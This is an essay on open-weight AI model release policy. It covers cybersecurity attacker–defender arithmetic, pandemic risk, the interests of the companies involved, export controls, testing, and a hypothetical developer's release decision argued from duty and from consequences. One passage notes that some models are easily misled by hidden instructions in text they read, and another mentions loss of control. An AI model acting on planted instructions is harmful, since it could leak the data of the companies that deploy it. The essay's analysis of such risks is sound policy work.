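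Whether attackers or defenders gain overall depends a good deal on how quickly defenders repair the flaws they find. Suppose a network has ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. Defenders repair a share *d* of the flaws, and the attacker then has a chance *a* of finding each one that remains. If the outcome for each flaw is independent of the others, the chance of a break-in is 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^10. The numbers in the table are invented.

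| Who has the new model | Share repaired, *d* | Attacker's chance per remaining flaw, *a* | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30% | 10% | 52% |
| Attackers only | 30% | 50% | 99% |
| Defenders only | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Both, with quick repairs | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Both, with slow repairs | 45% | 50% | 96% |

The signatories are right that defenders do very badly if only attackers have the new model. If both sides have it and defenders repair flaws quickly, the network is safer than before anyone had it. But if defenders repair only half as many flaws in time, the model makes the network much less safe. So a small hospital with nobody to install updates has reason to fear a release that a large software company could reasonably welcome.

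Defenders are best off when they alone have the model, as Project Glasswing's partners did for a few months. The case for publishing a model is therefore stronger when attackers can already get equivalent tools elsewhere than when the release would give them those tools.

### Why biology may be different

Amodei's main counterexample is biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help people use widely available materials to turn viruses into pandemic weapons quickly, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

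Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December, after large trials. Companies then had to make billions of doses, and health workers had to give them. A better AI model could speed up the design, but that was already the quickest step. Every dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured, whereas a software company can copy a fix to a million machines for almost nothing.

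An epidemic can grow far faster than that. If 100 people were infected and the number doubled every week, more than 100 million would be infected after 20 weeks. People can prepare quarantines and masks in advance to slow the spread, but having a language model's weights does little to help with either.

An attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill to grow a dangerous virus, and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss provide little evidence about whether a model can supply the skill. Amodei presents his fear as one that testing should confirm or refute. He seems right that defence is slow, but it is much less certain that an attack would be quick.

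The letter doesn't mention biology. The signatories' argument that attackers and defenders need comparable models is about cybersecurity, where millions of organisations have systems to protect. Far fewer people develop vaccines, so a developer could realistically vet them and give them a closed model. Restricting access would therefore hinder defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, and a mistake in biology could do more harm.

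A developer may be able to choose different degrees of openness for biology and cybersecurity. If data filtering, or the modular training that Amodei mentions, works on large models, a company could publish a strong coding model that knows little about dangerous viruses. That would address Amodei's worry about biology, but not the one about cyberattacks.

### Who stood to gain

Almost everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that open models help Nvidia sell chips, and that Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, benefits when those models are cheap. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to stop officials from deciding which models companies can offer, because it had recently had to work closely with the government before releasing one of its own models.

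Anthropic could lose customers to free models, and it was preparing to go public at a valuation that could exceed the $965 billion it had reached in May. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. A source told Axios that every few months these laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Amodei's denial was about a ban on open-weight models as a category, so it could be true even if Anthropic asked for narrower measures.

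A motive can explain why someone makes an argument, but it doesn't make the argument false. Amodei would profit if people believed that vaccines take longer to deliver than software repairs, which is true. Hugging Face did use an open model after closed models refused, though Nvidia would profit if people believed that Hugging Face needed one. Others can check these facts without trusting Amodei or Nvidia.

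A company's interests matter more when it asks others to rely on its word. Only Anthropic can see most of the records that would show who distilled Claude, so outsiders should want an independent party to examine those records before the government imposes sanctions. They should also consider that each side recommends policies that others would pay for. Tighter chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales, and public money for computing would help many of the signatories.

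A statement against a company's own interest is better evidence of sincerity than one that serves it. Amodei wrote that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would protect American developers from competition, but he opposed it anyway. Opposing the ban may have been an easy concession, because the industry had already united against one and he was answering accusations that he wanted it.

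### What each remedy could reduce

A policy that protects an American company from bad code may do nothing to stop a hacker in another country, though people often discussed these proposals as ways to deal with "Chinese AI" in general.

| Remedy | Risk it could reduce | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use by US companies | Hidden flaws in American products and dependence on Chinese developers | Misuse by criminals and foreign states |
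| Trade blacklisting | A developer's access to American technology and business | Copies of the weights that people already have |
| Chip export controls | A rival state's ability to train stronger models | Models already trained |
| Action against distillation | The speed at which rivals catch up | Progress from original research |
| Testing of all capable models | Misuse and loss of control, if someone can stop a model that fails | Releases by developers who ignore the tests |
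| Support for US open models | Dependence on China | Misuse, which it could increase |

Amodei argues that a ban on use by American companies would not address his two main fears. One is that an authoritarian government could build a more powerful model than any American one and keep it for its own army. The other is that criminals could use a model to help with an attack, and such criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is right that a ban would address neither, but he leaves out the danger to the businesses themselves. Just Security reports that Chinese models are unusually easy to mislead with instructions hidden in the text they read. A company that lets such a model act for it could lose data even if no one in China is involved.

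A ban limited to government and critical systems would reduce much of that danger with fewer drawbacks, and Congress has been considering this. A House bill introduced on October 1, the China FIREWALL Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models or software built on them, and the Senate's draft defence bill would place similar limits on the Defense Department. The Senate's text also covers models substantially derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, distillation or merging (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Neither proposal had become law by mid-October. The rule on derived models would be hard to enforce, because anyone can rename a downloaded model and build it into another product.

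A general ban would do wider harm. Brookings compares it to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, arguing that they raised prices for American buyers while Chinese carmakers won customers elsewhere. The House committees found that companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had adopted Chinese models, mainly for their cost, customisation and performance. The committees concluded that no American open model could match that combination.

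Putting a company on the Entity List restricts what Americans can supply to it but does not ban them from using its products. Just Security calls the list a puzzling way to control what Americans take from a company. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face could still use one of its models. Listing a company might discourage large American companies from signing hosting agreements with it. The Commerce Department has a more direct power over foreign technology in American supply chains, which it used in 2024 to prohibit products from the Russian security company Kaspersky. It could use the same power to stop American companies from hosting particular Chinese models.

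### Chips and distillation

By mid-October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese developer for distillation, according to Zhou. Since then it has acted mainly on chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, fewer than Ai2 used to train its largest Olmo 3 model. Exporters now also need licences to send such chips to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company.

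The rule would close the route that Kratsios accused Moonshot of using. It also removed the special export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had said it wouldn't enforce. The government therefore tightened control over the machines that train models while giving up a tool for controlling the models themselves. This fits the argument in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) that export controls can work at certain points in the process but cannot restore a developer's control over published weights.

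If Webster is right that Chinese companies publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve their own customers, tighter chip controls would give them more reason to publish. Their models would probably be weaker, but more of them might be open.

Anthropic has acted against distillation on its own. In October it said that new defences let outsiders extract 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning than before, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. It accepted some lost revenue and disruption for honest customers. It also asked other American providers to do the same, since distillers could move to a less protected service.

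These defences may eventually help settle how much distillation matters. If Chinese models keep pace without Claude's reasoning to learn from, Amodei has probably overestimated the effect of distillation. If they fall behind, he will have better evidence for his view, although the new chip rule could also cause them to fall behind.

### Testing and American alternatives

Testing has the broadest support of the proposed remedies. Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models to be tested, and the two Just Security articles both recommend testing, though they disagree about how hard to press China. One proposes allowing any model that passes onto the American market, whatever its origin. The other proposes using the results to justify restrictions, and predicts that no current Chinese model would pass.

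A test reduces risk only if someone acts on the result. The American government could keep a failed model out of American cloud services, but a hacker elsewhere could still download it. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to be effective, and hopes that China would cooperate against biological weapons because a pandemic would threaten it too. Chinese developers already have to get their government's approval before launching public AI services, though those checks focus mainly on political content.

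The August framework does much less than this. It is voluntary and covers closed models, although testing before release is more valuable for open models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The government also has limited capacity to test models. A former State Department official who argued for restrictions in Just Security estimates that a robust testing centre, with regular evaluations of Chinese models, would cost about $60 million a year.

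People who agree on little else support American open models. The signatories asked for cheaper access to computing and for shared datasets and testing tools. On November 20 the House committees, which see Chinese models as a threat, made building an American alternative their first recommendation. Companies have already begun building such models. Reflection released one with 501 billion parameters in October, after Nvidia invested about $800 million in the start-up.

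An American alternative would make it easier to stop using Chinese models and would reduce worry about flaws that only their developers know about. It wouldn't make misuse harder, because a criminal can remove the safeguards from an American model as easily as from a Chinese one. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) therefore wants the government to make safer open models a national priority. So far, researchers have tested the most promising safeguards only on small models.

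## One release decision argued from duty and from consequences

The two sides in July argued about open weights in general, but a developer decides about one model at a time. Suppose a company called Fenwick has trained a capable model and must decide whether to publish the weights. For simplicity, suppose also that its directors want only to do the right thing and ignore their own profits.

### Adding up the consequences

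Fenwick's staff estimate that people would gain 10 units a year from the published model, using units invented for this example. They also estimate a 1% chance each year that someone would use the model to cause a loss of 500 units. That is an average loss of 5 units a year, so the expected net gain in the first year is 5 units.

Then they hear that a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months. Once it does, people will have the same benefits and face the same dangers whatever Fenwick does. Fenwick's decision therefore makes a difference for only a third of the year, and the total falls to about plus 1.7.

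One engineer brings up the race model, in which close competition makes developers less careful. If publication added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000, the average loss would be 10, or 3.3 if only a third counts.

| What Fenwick counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit and misuse | 10 − 5 | +5 |
| The same, if a rival publishes in four months | (10 − 5) ÷ 3 | about +1.7 |
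| Benefit, misuse and race effect | 10 − 5 − 10 | −5 |
| The same, if a rival publishes in four months | (10 − 5 − 10) ÷ 3 | about −1.7 |

The rival's plan brings the total closer to zero but can't turn a bad release into a good one, because it reduces costs and benefits in the same proportion. If the rival took seven months instead, the two reduced totals would be plus 2.9 and minus 2.9. But the costs might not shrink along with the benefits. If four months were enough to start a race that nobody could stop, the whole cost of 10 would count against a gain of 1.7, for a total of minus 8.3.

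With everything else fixed, the decision depends on the figure of 0.1 percentage points. At 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000, the total is zero, so Fenwick should publish if the true figure is lower and hold back if it is higher. Nobody has measured this number. The marginal-risk method can help with misuse, although Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open weights add even there. No test of a model can show how its release will change other companies' behavior.

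Small risks are hard to detect. Hansson (2004) writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for a common fatal disease, even the most sensitive studies may miss an increase of one percentage point in lifetime risk. Fenwick's break-even figure is one-twentieth of that, and there is only one world to observe. The effect might even go the other way, since Stafford and colleagues found that developers who fall behind can be the reckless ones.

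Hansson also questions the use of averages for rare disasters. Averages work well for seat-belt laws, because a region has hundreds of road deaths a year and chance mostly evens out. Fenwick's catastrophe would happen once or not at all, and if it were bad enough, no later decisions could make up for it. The directors could reasonably give extra weight to the worst outcome, but they would then have to decide how much, and they can't measure that either.

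### Who may impose the risk?

The total of plus 5 combines gains and losses that may fall on different people. Suppose Fenwick's users get the whole benefit of 10, while outsiders bear the whole average loss of 5. If the benefit doubled, the total would rise to plus 15, but the outsiders would still be 5 worse off on average, so anyone who objected on their behalf would still have the same reason to object.

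Hansson makes this complaint about ordinary risk analysis, using the example of a polluting factory that benefits all of Sweden but endangers mainly its neighbours. In another of his examples, the managers of a chemical plant with a gas leak can either send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would kill ten people on average, yet Hansson thinks a rational person might still refuse to sacrifice the repairman. This example supports Fenwick's critics less than the factory does, because the risk from a published model may be spread thinly over millions of people, like the risk from the gas.

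Özcan warns in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without much better standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". Researchers normally ask the subjects of an experiment for consent, but Fenwick can't ask everyone, and giving everyone a veto over every risk would rule out driving too. Ignoring all risks below some fixed probability doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Hansson cites, objected that people who think stealing even a pin violates someone's rights have no principled way to choose that probability.

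Hansson has proposed elsewhere that we may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers and pedestrians, for example, both benefit from roads. Fenwick could try to meet this standard by paying to repair software that outsiders depend on, but the outsiders would have to gain more than the 5 they stood to lose. This would make the release fairer even if it didn't increase the total.

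Such a system also needs someone to answer for failures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, compares AI with aviation, where the public is most vulnerable but manufacturers and regulators are mainly responsible for preventing accidents. It found that comparable arrangements for AI were still new or missing, so Fenwick can't assume that its release would be part of a fair system.

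### Who has a claim to the weights?

Fenwick may also owe someone access. If it recruited researchers by promising to publish its models, as OpenAI did, they have a claim to publication whether the total is plus 5 or plus 1.7. A total of minus 1.7 might justify breaking the promise, but Fenwick would still owe them an explanation and perhaps a substitute, such as supervised access to the model.

Scientists might also have a claim to the weights if Fenwick had published findings about the model, and taxpayers might if it had taken public money. If it has done neither and made no promises, doubling the benefit to 20 would give it a better reason to release the weights, but wouldn't by itself give anyone a right to them.

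These answers hold under some changes in the numbers, but not all. If the chance of a loss of 500 rose from 1% to 50%, few people would insist that Fenwick keep its promise. If that chance fell to one in a billion, few would think outsiders had much to complain about.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate in their safety policies that they consider risk relative to competitors' models. These companies might weaken their safeguards if a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones. Under its 2025 policy, Meta considered whether a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* objects that this wording leaves it unclear whether a model would meet that test if another model could do the same harm.

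A developer can avoid the problem by using a fixed standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes marginal risk from a standard set at one point in time. Under a fixed standard, the rival's plan would not affect whether Fenwick's model counted as too dangerous.

The rival's plan is still relevant to a forecast. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) uses similar reasoning about people who take lucrative jobs to give the money away. If someone else would have done the same job, taking it may change little. MacAskill also considers objections about doing harm and about integrity. Both could apply to Fenwick, because it would still be the company that released the model first, even if the rival were going to publish in four days. The release would then have almost no effect on the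 overall outcome, but someone who thinks Fenwick mustn't take part in a wrong would object just as strongly.

Fenwick and its rival might also be using each other as an excuse. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, describes Ann and Ben, who own factories on the same river. Each employs 100 people, and the waste from either factory is enough to ruin a fishing community of 100. All 300 people keep their livelihoods if both factories produce cleanly, but only the 200 workers do if both pollute. If only one produces cleanly, it goes out of business and the fish die anyway, so only the other factory's 100 workers keep their livelihoods. Each owner would pollute whatever the other did, so neither can improve matters alone, and neither is at fault under a theory that judges each act only by its consequences.

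Pinkert rejects the simple reply that each owner should do whatever would be best if everyone did it, because Ann would then destroy 100 jobs without saving any fish. He argues instead that each owner should be ready to produce cleanly if the other does, and that an owner who is unwilling to cooperate is at fault even when cooperating alone would achieve nothing.

If Fenwick's directors would publish even if the rival held back, they can't excuse themselves by pointing to the rival, whose own choice may depend on what it expects from them. If they are willing to hold back but the rival is certain to publish, they have a much better excuse. They should also state that willingness publicly, since the rival can't respond to it otherwise.

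Rendall (2015), in *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference*, writes that even if the argument that "someone else will" justified rich countries' continued high emissions, it couldn't excuse business as usual. By the same reasoning, even if that argument justified publishing Fenwick's model, Fenwick would still have to test the model and remove whatever dangerous knowledge it could.

Sometimes a developer's contribution is small rather than zero. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes on the philosopher Jonathan Glover, explains his example of 100 bandits who rob 100 villagers of their lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from each villager's plate. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, but together the bandits take every villager's lunch. Glover counts each bandit as having taken a whole lunch. If ten releases each added a risk too small to detect and together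 caused a loss of 500, then by the same principle each release would account for 50.

### Five careful developers

Suppose five developers each have a model like Fenwick's, and releasing it would do more harm than good. All five mean well, but each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%. With 20 developers, it would be about 88%.

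*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. When anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, and that member is likely to overestimate the value of acting. This can happen even if none of the developers is selfish or biased. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which any one of many people could have done. Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

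Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing evidence, discounting one's own judgment, or deferring to the group. In a model where the spread in projects' values equals the spread in people's errors when judging them, the only person who can act should go ahead whenever the project looks worthwhile. If four people can act, each should go ahead only if the project looks better than break-even by at least one standard deviation of the error. A majority vote works even better. For the vote to go wrong, at least three of Fenwick's five developers would have to be wrong together, which has a probability of about 0.9%.

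These figures are correct only if the developers make mistakes independently. Real developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so they may all overlook the same danger. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong release would be 10%, and a vote wouldn't reduce it.

The calculation also assumes that the developers don't treat each other's silence as evidence. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, considers people who could each publish a risky paper. Your decision matters only if nobody else publishes, and in that case the others probably think publication is harmful, which is a reason to doubt your own judgment. But if everyone stays silent for this reason, their silence is no longer evidence of what they think, and the reason for doubt disappears. In the post's solution, a person who thinks the paper is good publishes it only some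 of the time.

For 15 people who are each right 75% of the time, that probability is about 15%. With this value, the post's formulas show that someone publishes a harmful paper about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own judgment, but a useful paper stays unpublished about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time, so even very rational people do better by talking to one another.

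### When secrecy is the mistake

A group can make the opposite mistake if any member can block a release. Suppose the model is safe, all five developers have to approve it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. They will then block the release 41% of the time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) favorably describes the rule at rocket launches, where a single "no-go" stops the countdown. That rule makes sense for a rocket that can fly tomorrow, but a permanent veto could keep a useful model from people for years.

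*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects to a general bias against acting alone. It cites people such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. Conformity, punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold such people back, so the post recommends arguing about specific harms instead of adding another reason to defer to others.

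Bostrom and colleagues accept that historical examples may support acting alone. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. But they suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority.

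How to correct an AI developer's bias depends on which way the developer already leans. A company that sells access to its model has a financial reason to judge that publishing it is too dangerous, and urging more caution could make that bias worse. A chipmaker that profits from free models has the opposite bias. Since only a release is irreversible, a short delay to consult others is easier to defend than a general preference for secrecy.

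A vote among developers also leaves out nearly everyone the release would affect, even people who could have built such a model but decided not to because they thought it dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems without settling them. Someone who cares only about accuracy might add a few independent experts to the vote, but someone who cares about consent would want the public to have a say even if that made the decision no more accurate.

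### A rule that rivals can rely on

So far Fenwick has considered one release, but it could instead agree with its rival that both will withhold any model that fails a certain test. Fenwick's directors now have to consider money. Suppose this rule costs each company 1 a year for nine years and 20 in the tenth, when a dangerous model would be very profitable. Suppose also that in the tenth year the other company's restraint is worth 40 to each of them. If both keep the rule, each ends up 11 ahead over the ten years (40 minus 29).

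If the companies decide case by case, both will be tempted to drop the rule in the tenth year, because each saves 20 that way whatever the other does. If both drop it, they lose the 40 and have paid 9 for nothing. A company that expects this has little reason to start following the rule. The rule is valuable only if each company believes the other will keep it when it becomes expensive, and deciding afresh for each release can't provide that assurance.

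The clauses that GovAI describes could cause a similar problem if they let a company relax its safeguards just when a competitor makes them a disadvantage. But a promise to hold back as long as a rival does is the kind of conditional cooperation that Pinkert recommends, and it gives the rival a reason to hold back too. A promise to hold back only until the disadvantage becomes too great gives the rival no such reason. *Who Can Say No?* asks every developer to state publicly who can stop a release, what would trigger that decision, and whether it would stand if competitors continued. Fenwick's rival would want the same answers and some way to check them.

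Scientists have sometimes kept such a rule. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the work. The pause lasted less than a year, and much less money was probably at stake than would be in a pause on AI.

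People who believe they owe others restraint may be better partners here than people who only find it useful. If Fenwick's directors would keep the rule in the tenth year because they had promised to, the rival can rely on them. A strategist therefore has a reason to want partners who aren't purely strategic. The rule still has to be a good one, since partners who reliably kept a promise to withhold every model forever would probably do harm.

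### Where the two approaches agree

Duty and consequences both support testing before release. Developers owe the people they endanger reasonable care, and anyone calculating consequences needs the results.

The two approaches may still disagree about what to do with the results. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the best closed models, which makes sense if only added risk matters. Özcan and colleagues would not release a model if nobody can release it safely, which is closer to a duty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved both how to define acceptable risk and how to trade it off against other goals.

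The table gives the usual tendencies, but individuals will differ, especially over which duties they recognise and how they rate the risks. The row on licences draws on Vagle's proposal.

| Policy | Arguments from duty | Arguments from consequences | Where they converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights by default | For, if the developer promised it or the public paid; against, if outsiders face grave risks | For, if the model is weak or equal models are already public | On models too weak to do grave harm |
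| Banning all open weights | Mostly against, because of free speech and users' control | Mostly against, because most models do more good than harm | Against a general ban |
| Testing capable models before release | For, as reasonable care | For, as a source of missing evidence | On testing, but not on the pass mark |
| Allowing a release because rivals have equal models | Usually against | Often for, if the added risk is small | Rarely |
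| Supervised access for researchers | For, so that others can check claims | For, because it keeps much of the scientific benefit at less risk | Yes, unless users also have a right to control their tools |
| Licences with prompt court review | For, if the state restricts publication at all | For, if review corrects mistakes without long delays | On quick, reasoned decisions |
| Protecting or compensating outsiders | For, even if it costs more than it saves | For, if it prevents enough harm or makes developers more careful | On cheap, effective protection |
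| A shared rule on when to hold back | For, if the people affected have a say | For, if rivals keep it | On a rule that is fair and that others can verify |
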